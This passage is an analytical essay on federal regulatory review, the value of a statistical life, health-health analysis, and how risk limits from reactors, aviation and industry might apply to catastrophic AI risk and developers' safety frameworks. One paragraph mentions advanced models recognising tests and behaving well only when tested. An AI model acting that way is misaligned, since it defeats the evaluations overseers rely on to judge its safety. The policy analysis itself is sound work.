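OIRA went further in an October 2025 memo, in which its acting head, Jeffrey Clark, encouraged agencies to repeal rules on legal grounds instead of relying on economic analysis. Dobkin and colleagues report that he cut the maximum review time for deregulation from 120 days to 28, or 14 if the agency considers a rule plainly unlawful. According to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025), the memo also presumes that agencies can skip some of the usual analysis when they deregulate. The exemption does not apply when agencies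 want to add protection.

Another order (Federal Register, 2025) extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, but not to the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In May 2025 OIRA finished reviewing a rule from the communications regulator, its first from that agency since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The nuclear regulator must now submit its rules and guidance too (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). OIRA received one of its security rules on 25 November 2026, and the rule was among the 181 pending reviews listed in the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*.

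The Supreme Court has since made it harder for these agencies to resist. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

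More control over agencies doesn't let the White House decide what statutes mean. The order on independent agencies makes the president's and attorney general's legal opinions binding on federal employees, but judges can disagree. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the government now wins about half of such disputes, down from about 70%.

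### Whether review has narrowed the spread

Central review has aligned the numbers agencies use in their analyses more than the rules they issue. The clearest case is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which doubled its VSL for children in 2024 and said that White House guidance didn't bind it because it was an independent agency. It dropped the doubling in 2026, citing the new order.

But the alignment of inputs is incomplete, and some of it is being undone. Cecot's essay in *The Regulatory Review* points out that the Trump administration disbanded the group that produced shared estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases. EPA has stopped putting a money value on deaths from soot and smog, so for those deaths it no longer matters how close its VSL is to other agencies'. Many analyses were incomplete even before these changes. OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal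 Regulations* for the 2023 fiscal year covers 58 major rules from executive agencies, of which only 19 had money values for both benefits and costs. About half of the 58 mainly moved money between people. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt tax and benefit rules from cost-benefit analysis because the usual methods don't suit them.

The evidence on outcomes is worse for OIRA. OSHA issued a final rule on formaldehyde in 1987, six years after review began, although Morrall had estimated that the proposal would cost $72 billion per life. In 2010, nearly three decades after review began, the government issued a positive train control rule that cost about $165 million per equivalent life at a 3% discount rate. That is several times the cost per life of the DES ban, the most expensive issued rule in Morrall's first table, which comes to roughly $37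 million in 2009 dollars at the same rate if the cancers would have appeared after 30 years. OIRA couldn't have stopped the train rule, because Congress had ordered it.

These are extreme cases, and a fair test would have to include rules that were never issued. Many of the costliest proposals in Morrall's table were screened out, but his figures don't separate OIRA's influence from the agencies' own judgment. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had improved some rules but had only a limited effect overall. Review has probably stopped some very expensive rules where agencies had a choice, but done little to narrow the spread that comes from statutes.

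Some critics want stronger review for this reason. Graham Owens of Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, wants Congress to write the 1993 order into law and make independent agencies follow it permanently. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, Owens (2026) points to two independent agencies that cut regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in a year. That figure covers only costs, so it doesn't show whether the repeals were worthwhile.

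Others think review is biased against protection. Nicholas Bagley and Revesz argued in 2006 that OIRA examines rules agencies want to issue but rarely their failures to act, so it corrects overregulation more often than underregulation. The recent changes strengthen this criticism. Dudley, the former OIRA head, generally supports economic review but worries that the shorter deadlines will reduce analytical rigour and accountability. The law professor Dan Farber is more critical. His *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) calls EPA's claimed savings from repeals flimsy, and his *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) argues that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they repeal.

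Both groups can be right, because OIRA can be too weak to stop an expensive rule that Congress has ordered and still be too hard on a cheap one that an agency could choose to issue. Better analysis would help with the cheap rule, but the expensive one follows from a law that only Congress can change. In 1995 the House passed a bill that would have let a cost-benefit test override many health and safety statutes, but a similar bill failed in the Senate.

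## Whether the cost of regulation itself causes deaths

Some economists think a safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents if its cost per life saved is high enough. Companies cover the cost of compliance by raising prices or cutting wages, which leaves people with less to spend on doctors, safer cars and better food, and poorer people die younger. Health-health analysis compares the deaths a rule causes in this way with the deaths it prevents. An agency would struggle to defend a rule that killed more people than it saved, even where Congress forbids the agency to weigh lives against money.

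### From "richer is safer" to a price per death

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the argument famous. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he pointed out that people became safer from accidents and disease as they became richer between 1870 and 1970. In a 1981 version for financial analysts, he added that people in Britain with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. But a century of growth also brought vaccines, sewers and safety laws, so the trend doesn't show how many lives a little extra income would save.

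*Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (Keeney, 1990) estimates how many deaths the cost of regulation could cause. Keeney, a decision analyst, took data on death rates at different incomes and assumed that low incomes caused the higher death rates, which let him calculate how many more people would die if a regulation made families slightly poorer. His best-known estimate was one death for every $7.25 million of cost, in 1980 dollars. He called the calculations illustrative and gave many caveats.

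In 1991 a federal appeals court in Washington sent a rule back to OSHA for a better explanation. The rule required employers to lock or tag machines so that nobody could switch them on during maintenance. In a separate opinion, Judge Stephen Williams argued that stricter regulation doesn't always make workers safer, because it lowers their incomes, and he cited a figure of $7.5 million per death from Keeney's paper.

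Williams also cited research by Jack Hadley and Anthony Osei, who found that a 1% rise in income was associated with a fall of about 0.05% in mortality. In 1990, about 2.15 million Americans died, and total personal income in the US was about $4.9 trillion. At those levels, Hadley and Osei's result implies roughly one death for every $45 million of lost income, which is about four times Keeney's figure after adjusting for inflation.

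### The White House's 22 deaths

In March 1992 OMB, the White House budget office, used Keeney's figure to hold up an OSHA rule that would have extended limits on hundreds of air contaminants to construction, shipping and farming. OSHA expected the rule to cost up to $163 million a year and prevent 8 to 13 deaths. OMB divided $163 million by $7.5 million and concluded that the cost would cause about 22 deaths a year. It suspended its review and told OSHA to consider these deaths. Twelve Democratic senators protested to President George H. W. Bush, calling OMB's action "dangerous" and "cruelly insensitive", according to Reason's *Regulation* (1992).

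OMB's calculation was wrong even on Keeney's assumptions, because it divided a cost estimated in 1992 by $7.5 million, a figure in 1980 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that figure was nearly $13 million, which gives about 13 extra deaths instead of 22. The rule might therefore have prevented as many deaths as it caused.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), had more basic objections. GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) points out that illness can make people poor, and that education can make them both richer and healthier. Keeney told the auditors that OMB hadn't applied his model properly, although he agreed with the spirit of its approach.

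GAO also calculated that the rule would cost construction workers only $29 a year each, even if they bore the industry's whole cost, and thought so small a loss very unlikely to damage anyone's health. But if every $7.5 million lost causes one death, losing $29 raises a worker's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 260,000, which adds up to 19 deaths across five million workers. No worker would notice such an increase, but regulators count reductions of that size as benefits. A better objection is that in Keeney's data, men's death rates barely changed once their family income passed $20,000 in 1980 dollars. If that pattern holds, costs that fall on better-off families would cause very few deaths.

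### A cutoff based on what people spend on health

Viscusi found a way to calculate the cutoff without using the correlation between income and death rates, in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994). Suppose people spend a fraction *m* of each extra dollar on protecting their own health. If a regulation takes *C* dollars from them, they cut that spending by *m* × *C*. People buy safety until its price reaches their VSL, so whenever they cut a total of one VSL from this spending, one more of them can be expected to die:

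deaths caused = *m* × *C* / VSL

Setting the number of deaths to one and solving for *C* gives

cutoff = VSL / *m*

If the VSL is $10 million and people cut their health spending by 10 cents for every dollar they lose (*m* = 0.1), a loss of $100 million reduces health spending by $10 million and leads to one death. Viscusi himself estimated in 1994 that rules start to cause more deaths than they prevent when they cost somewhere between $30 million and $70 million per life saved.

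*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) applied the formula to newer data. It estimated that Americans devote 10.9% to 17.8% of their income to health care, depending on how much employer and government spending one counts, and assumed that a 1% rise in income raises health spending by 0.7%. Multiplying the two gives an *m* between 0.076 and 0.125. With a VSL of $9.4 million, the cutoff was $75.4 million to $123.2 million in 2015 dollars. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raised the cutoff to $108.5 million for 2019, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million.

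Inflation explains only part of the gap between this figure and Keeney's. In 2015 dollars, Keeney's $7.25 million becomes $18.8 million, less than a fifth of the $99.3 million midpoint that Broughel and Viscusi calculated for that year. Most of the rest comes from Keeney's assumption that income accounts for the entire difference in death rates between rich and poor. His figure is also hard to reconcile with how people spend their money, because a cutoff of $18.8 million and a VSL of $9.4 million would mean that people spend half of every extra dollar on reducing their risk of death.

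But the newer figure may be too high, because people also buy safety when they choose a car or a neighbourhood. If counting those purchases raised *m* to 0.2, the cutoff would fall to about $50 million. The 2017 range also leaves out uncertainty about the VSL. If *m* is 0.1, HHS's current VSL range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million gives a cutoff between $66 million and $215 million.

Broughel and Viscusi recommend the method partly because it compares the deaths a regulation prevents with the deaths its cost causes, so agencies could use it where the law rules out cost-benefit analysis. But their cutoff is the VSL divided by a fraction, so anyone who distrusts the VSL has the same reason to distrust the cutoff. GAO had already concluded that OMB's calculation was a form of cost-benefit analysis, which the courts don't allow for OSHA's health standards.

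### Whether losing money kills people

Neither method shows that people die when they lose money. Keeney assumed it, and Viscusi's formula is based on the assumption that people with less income cut back on health spending that would have kept them alive.

Lotteries offer a better test, because chance decides who gets richer. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016), in *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, followed Swedish lottery players and found no evidence that wealth affected adults' death rates. About 75% of the winnings were between roughly $20,000 and $800,000, according to Marginal Revolution's *Lottery Winners Don’t Get Healthier* (2016). Their sample was large enough to rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one-sixth as large as the ordinary correlation between wealth and death suggests.

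If income in the United States also causes less than a sixth of the difference in death rates, Keeney's cutoff should be more than six times as high. That would put it above $113 million in 2015 dollars, close to the estimates from Viscusi's formula. But that formula depends on people using more health care when they have more money, and the lottery winners didn't. As *m* approaches zero, the cutoff rises without limit.

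Swedes have access to health care whatever their wealth, and Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) confine their conclusion to rich countries with extensive safety nets. The effect of wealth on mortality could be larger in the United States. Broughel and Chambers (2021), in *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States*, cite an experiment in which the American tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people who had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance. People who got the letter were more likely to take out insurance, and the middle-aged among them were less likely to die. This is good evidence that health insurance saves lives, but a rule that costs people $29 a year will rarely make them give up their insurance.

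Other studies of sudden changes in income, many of which Broughel and Viscusi review, have conflicting results. An earlier Swedish lottery study found that winners were less likely to die, and a study of casinos on Native American land found that deaths in the surrounding county fell by 2% four or more years after a casino opened. Casinos also bring jobs and public buildings, so extra income may not fully explain the drop. But when a change in the law gave some older Americans larger pensions than others, those with the larger pensions died at a higher rate. In other studies, low-income workers who received larger tax credits smoked more, and drug deaths rose around the days when benefit payments arrived.

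Broughel and Viscusi argue that most of the studies that found no effect were too short, or looked at adults even though poverty harms people mostly in childhood. This is a reasonable point about growing up poor, but it is weaker support for their cutoff, because the Swedish researchers also studied the winners' children and found effects close to zero on most outcomes, apart from more use of health care and possibly less obesity.

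The case that regulatory costs cause deaths is stronger when a rule puts some people out of work, because unemployment is a much larger shock than a slightly higher price. *Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1994) lists the stress of job loss among the ways these costs could kill. An analyst could estimate those deaths from the number of people likely to lose their jobs, instead of applying one cutoff to every dollar of cost.

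### Compliance spending is also somebody's income

When a factory spends $100 million on ventilation, the people who make and install the fans receive that money, but the rule can still have a cost. If the installers would otherwise have been fitting kitchens, they earn about the same either way, and consumers lose the value of the kitchens that aren't fitted. If the installers would have been unemployed, the rule raises their incomes, and any health benefit to them offsets some of the harm to the people who pay.

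A single national cutoff also doesn't account for who pays a rule's costs and who receives the money. One American study that Broughel and Viscusi review put the cutoff for the richest fifth of the population at about twice the cutoff for the poorest fifth. On that estimate, a rule that took $100 million from rich shareholders and paid it to poor workers would prevent about twice as many deaths by raising the workers' incomes as it caused by lowering the shareholders' incomes. The effect can be reversed if a rule mainly raises the price of things that poor people buy.

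### Federal regulation and deaths by state

Broughel and Chambers tried to measure the effect of regulation on deaths directly by comparing the 50 states at four points in time. Every state is subject to the same federal rules, so they gave each state a regulation score based on how heavily the government regulates its main industries. They then combined death rates from 12 kinds of chronic illness into a mortality index. A 1% increase in the regulation score was associated with an increase of 0.53% to 1.35% in the index. The version published in *Risk Analysis* in 2022 also puts the cutoff at $38.6 million, about a third of the earlier estimate, according to *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States*, a summary by ASAHP, an association of health-profession schools.

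The result is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The index is a percentile ranking, so a 1% increase in it doesn't mean 1% more deaths. It also leaves out deaths from injuries, which many safety rules exist to prevent, so it can't show whether regulation causes more deaths than it prevents.

The results also do not fit the theory that regulation causes deaths by making people poorer. If it did, the link between regulation and mortality should shrink once the analysis holds income constant. When Broughel and Chambers added income, education, unemployment and inequality to their simplest model, the estimate rose slightly, from 1.30 to 1.35. Income had no statistically significant relationship with the index.

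Something else about states with heavily regulated industries could explain the pattern. A state that depends on coal or chemicals may have more deaths because its industries are declining or because its workers are exposed to more pollution. The analysis controls for permanent differences between states, but not for changes like these. The estimate also fell to 0.70 and was no longer statistically significant when Broughel and Chambers left out the South and kept all their other controls.

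Comparisons between states can point the other way. Jennifer Karas Montez and colleagues compared state policies in eight areas, including gun safety, labour and tobacco, and found that more conservative policies were generally associated with higher death rates among working-age people, according to Medical Xpress' *Conservative state policies generally associated with higher mortality* (2022). This too is only a correlation, and it concerns state policies rather than federal rules.

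### Which rules would fail

The table applies both cutoffs to measures discussed earlier, with costs in 2019 dollars. Keeney's best-known figure is about $20 million in those dollars. The cost calculations for brakes, cameras and train control treat injuries as fractions of a death.

| Measure | Cost per life saved | Keeney's cutoff ($20 million) | Broughel and Viscusi's cutoff ($83 million to $134 million) |
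|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakes | Under $1 million | Passes | Passes |
| Rear-view cameras | $19 million to $31 million | Probably fails | Passes |
| Ban on DES in cattle feed, 3% discount rate | $45 million | Fails | Passes |
| Ban on DES in cattle feed, 10% discount rate | $325 million | Fails | Fails |
| Ban on asbestos pipe (overturned) | $89 million to $157 million | Fails | Uncertain |
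| Ban on asbestos shingles (overturned) | $148 million to $218 million | Fails | Fails |
| Positive train control | $197 million to $221 million | Fails | Fails |
| Air marshals | About $210 million | Fails | Fails |

The two DES rows assume that the cancers would have appeared 30 years after exposure. If deaths from lower incomes also take 30 years to appear, discounting shrinks both sides of the comparison equally. The ban should then be judged by its undiscounted figure, about $19 million, which passes even Keeney's test. Morrall's figure of $92.5 million for workplace arsenic would fail without this correction but pass easily with it. OSHA's proposed formaldehyde rule, at $72 billion per life saved, would fail at any plausible discount rate.

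OSHA's air contaminants rule would also have passed. At Viscusi's 1994 range of $30 million to $70 million in spending per death, its cost would have caused 2 to 6 deaths a year, fewer than the 8 to 13 it was supposed to prevent.

Broughel and Viscusi found that nine EPA air-pollution rules passed comfortably, at average costs of $0.2 million to $24 million per life saved. They warn that the rules might still increase deaths, because the evidence doesn't rule out that the rules save nobody. That is true, but the evidence also doesn't rule out that small losses of income cause no deaths.

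A rule can pass this test even when it costs far more than people would pay for its benefits. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents 20 deaths, or $50 million per life. At a cutoff of $108.5 million, its cost causes about nine deaths, so it saves about 11 lives on balance and passes. But at a VSL of $14 million, the people it protects would have paid only $280 million for the 20 lives, and they lose $1 billion that they could have spent on things they wanted more.

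The cutoff is always higher than the VSL because people spend only part of each extra dollar on safety. Any rule that fails health-health analysis would therefore also fail an ordinary benefit-cost test if preventing deaths were its only benefit. Many rules have other benefits, so failing health-health analysis doesn't prove that a rule is a mistake. For example, OSHA expected its air contaminants rule to prevent 31,000 illnesses a year, but OMB's comparison counted only deaths.

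## Whether other industries' risk limits support a strict limit for AI

Regulators allow reactors and airliners only a tiny chance of disaster. Advanced AI could kill far more people than either, so many people who worry about it think it should meet a limit at least as strict. But how strict depends on which industry's limit is the starting point, and on how one adjusts that limit as the possible deaths rise from dozens to billions.

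### The argument from consistency

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known version of this argument. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He says they admit instead that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

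Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that Russell takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a reactor meltdown and argues that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples fit a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000, or roughly a 10% risk spread over a century. If the same 10% risk fell within the next ten years, AI would be one million to ten million times too dangerous.

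Russell starts from a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, which is stricter than the actual rules. The American limit on the risk of damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times higher. The designers of some newer reactors calculate much smaller risks than that, but American regulators don't require his figure. He then sets the limit for extinction from AI only ten to a hundred times lower than his meltdown figure, which is lenient because extinction would kill vastly more people. His limit is therefore his own rough judgment and doesn't follow from nuclear regulation.

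Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) illustrates the argument by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Others want to copy the nuclear industry's methods more than its numerical risk limits. A former safety lead at OpenAI wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026).

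Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue more modestly in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company can compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons only if it measures both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Otherwise it may guard closely against one and leave a much larger risk from the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

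*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes copying aviation more closely. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure, and statistical tests would show whether a system met it. The paper demonstrates the method on an automatic braking system for cars, and the tests don't cover deliberate attacks. The method therefore suits a car much better than a general-purpose model whose users may be the attackers.

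### Whether reactors and aircraft are the right comparison

Someone who wanted a lax limit could compare AI with driving or air pollution instead. Road crashes kill about 120 of every million people in the United States each year, and the roads stay open. Air pollution kills millions of people a year worldwide, and governments reduce it only gradually.

The usual reply is that road deaths happen in separate crashes, none of which could kill everyone, so the survivors can learn from them and redesign the roads. Drivers also get much of the benefit of driving and have some control over the danger, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI or agreed to its development.

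Even regimes that guard against large accidents don't share a single standard that a limit for AI could match. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from other industries that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach". Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. British officials considered 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss considered 1 in a billion unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

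Regulators agree much more closely on limits for one person's risk, and many use 1 in a million a year. But most seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had worked out the figure independently.

The choice of industry matters less if the danger from AI is as large as Russell thinks. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 100 a year. That is more than 80 times the risk of dying on American roads and ten times the highest risk that Britain normally lets a worker face. No regime discussed so far would accept it. But if the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, AI is much safer than driving and still a thousand times over Russell's limit. Whether that risk is acceptable then depends on whether AI is held to the standard for roads or the one for reactors.

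### Setting a limit without a failure record

Aviation regulators worked out their one-in-a-billion standard from the accident record of earlier airliners. AI has no comparable record, so estimates of its largest risks come from models and expert judgment. Experience alone could never show that it met Russell's limit. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below *p*, one needs about

3/*p* years without a failure

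which is 300 million years if *p* is one in a hundred million.

Nuclear engineers can't wait that long either, so they calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of a plant's parts. Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion times if their failures are independent. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something disables all three at once, the risk is about 100,000 times as high. A flood might do this in a reactor, and an AI model might do it by recognizing when it is being tested and behaving well in every test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes such a calculation harder to trust.

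Better risk models can help where their predictions can be checked against data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a six-step method for estimating risk and applies it to cyberattacks. If a cyberattack model predicts a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't appear in yearly figures, analysts can investigate why, but they can't check a forecast of extinction this way.

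Russell would say that companies have to prove their systems are safe, so missing evidence counts against them. This is reasonable, but if no company can prove that its risk is below one in a hundred million, the limit works as a ban. Its supporters would then need to defend a ban, and the exact number would matter little.

A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of a possible biological attack, from the idea to the release, to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. They also want regulators to check the results.

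### Limits that are too strict, and benefits forgone

Some existing limits, such as the ban on the dye Orange No. 17, are probably mistakes, and a government that copied the strictest limits could copy those mistakes. But even if reactor limits and Russell's limit are both a thousand times too strict, Russell's corrected limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year, and a yearly risk of 1 in 100 would still be a thousand times higher.

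The benefits that a limit would delay are a more serious objection. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year then costs 600,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = about 1 in 13,000

If a year's delay would halve a 10% risk, it would save 400 million expected lives. But if it would only reduce the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, it would save about 80,000 expected lives, while postponing AI's benefits would lead to 600,000 deaths. Russell's limit could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if AI is already fairly safe and its benefits are large. These estimates include only people alive today, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays.

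*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the risk of extinction against the economic growth that AI might bring. In its model, a one-off risk of extinction is worth taking only if it is below 0.28%. That is about 280,000 times Russell's yearly limit, but about a thirty-sixth of the 10% risk that some AI executives have estimated. If AI instead brought a continuing risk that rose with consumption, the model finds that developing it would never be worthwhile. These results depend heavily on how much people value extra consumption, but they suggest that one can take the benefits seriously and still reject a 10% risk.

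A risk limit can account for benefits if regulators loosen it for more valuable activities. Maritime regulators did something similar. Measuring benefit by company revenue, they used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it can leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

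### From fifty deaths to eight billion

The precedents conflict even more when applied to extinction. If something has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk of dying from it is also 1 in a million. That meets the individual limit many regulators use, although the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year.

Britain's limit for major industrial sites, one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years, gives a very different answer. If the tolerated frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the yearly limit for 8 billion deaths is

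1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion

| Starting point | Method | Yearly limit on killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | Same risk for each person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Common individual limit | Same risk for each person | 1 in a million |
| Russell's proposal | His own judgment | 1 in 100 million |
| British limit for 50 deaths | Inverse proportion | 1 in 800 billion |
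| Swiss acceptable level for 1,000 deaths | Inverse proportion | 1 in 800,000 trillion |

The two British rows differ by a factor of 80 million, although both limits come from the same regulator.

A limit of 1 in 800 billion is too strict to be sensible. Making the limit inversely proportional to the number of deaths keeps expected deaths at one a century, so the limit would allow the whole AI industry no more expected deaths than one industrial site. People already live with the risk of an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, which hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years. The limit would be about 8,000 times lower than that risk. Setting it also requires extrapolating from a limit based on one group of industrial sites to an event 160 million times as deadly.

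A limit of 1 in a million is probably too lax, because regulators designed individual limits for hazards that leave almost everyone else alive. Extinction would leave no survivors and prevent all future generations, and a limit on each living person's risk doesn't account for that. Russell's figure lies between these extremes, but so do many others, and the precedents don't show which to choose.

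A limit also has to specify what it covers. American rocket rules used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, at 0.00003 expected casualties each, before regulators replaced these with a single limit of 0.0001. If a government allowed each AI model an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million and companies released 100 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in a million a year.

### What developers say they will tolerate

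At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Twelve developers have since published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models and when they will add safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. The assessors took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them had helped write, so a developer could dispute the exact scores.

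Most frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that reaching such a threshold mainly shows that harm is possible, while its likelihood also depends on other factors, such as who wants to cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, because nobody can enforce them consistently without a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers define their risk tiers differently and leave different margins between test results and thresholds. Two companies could therefore stay within their own thresholds while taking very different risks.

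xAI did adopt a number. It promised to keep its models' rate of dishonest answers below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which limits lying in a test but not the probability of a catastrophe. By June 2026 it had replaced the number with general wording, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, developers' own accounts failed to identify 64% of the important changes. A language model did the initial coding and Zhu reviewed only part of it individually, so the percentages are approximate.

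Developers have some reason to stay vague about their risk limits, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that commits to a numerical limit takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes the risk a society will withstand from the threshold at which somebody must act. A company can choose when to add safeguards to its own product, but it has no authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

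### Marginal risk

Many developers avoid the comparison with reactors by measuring marginal risk, which is how much a new model raises the danger above some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this generally sensible. If people can already get the same help with a cyberattack from another model, one more model adds little danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would therefore require only light checks for downloadable models much less capable than the best closed ones, and the most intensive checks for any that surpass them.

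The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 before modern AI, existing models have raised it to 11 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 12 in 1,000. The new model would add 1 in 1,000 to the current risk, but AI as a whole would have added 11 in 1,000. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten more models could add another 10 in 1,000 to the yearly risk without any of them exceeding a marginal limit of 1 in 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem.

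Competition can weaken safeguards. GovAI reports that some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies also take into account models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such a company to a laboratory with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Few readers would excuse the laboratory because others were careless too. The discussion under the post includes a more extreme example, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Any two of them together have a 96% chance, and the third raises it to 99.2%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, although it would be 80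 if the other two didn't exist.

A company can fairly argue that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on, but a government can't, because it can regulate every developer in its territory at once and negotiate with other countries about the rest. Without AI, the risk from a new danger such as losing control of AI would be practically zero, so the marginal risk of the whole industry is the total risk.

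Other industries use marginal risk too, but they choose the baseline differently. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no riskier than the best existing ones. The American nuclear goal for early deaths uses residents' risk from accidents of every kind as its baseline, so a reactor can't meet it just by being no more dangerous than existing reactors.

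## What statistical-life values imply for spending on AI catastrophe risk

Someone who can't decide how much AI risk is tolerable can instead ask how much reducing it is worth. Suppose a programme would cut the chance that AI kills every American by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.9%. There are about 340 million Americans, so the programme would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $14 million each, that is worth about $4.8 trillion, or 15% of a year's GDP.

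Governments have also saved lives at much lower and much higher prices, and the inconsistency passes straight into the answer.

| Price per life | Precedent | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Value per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | The cost of collapsible steering columns | $34 billion | $100 |
| $14 million | The VSL in two US departments | $4.8 trillion | $14,000 |
| $100 million | Less than air marshals or positive train control cost | $34 trillion | $100,000 |

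The precedents don't deserve equal weight. Steering columns cost far less than the government would have paid for them. Their price matters only if an equally cheap measure is still available and the AI programme would divert money from it. The $100 million figure comes from measures that fail a benefit-cost test, so using it for AI would repeat the mistake. The range that HHS recommends, $6.6 million to $21.5 million, makes the cut in risk worth between $2.2 trillion and $7.3 trillion. That value is still very uncertain, but its upper end is about three times its lower end, compared with a thousand times for the precedents.

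### A programme for three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar calculation for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, counting only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They put the combined risk over a century at 17% or more, using estimates mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, including 10% for AI. If the risk is the same in every decade, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

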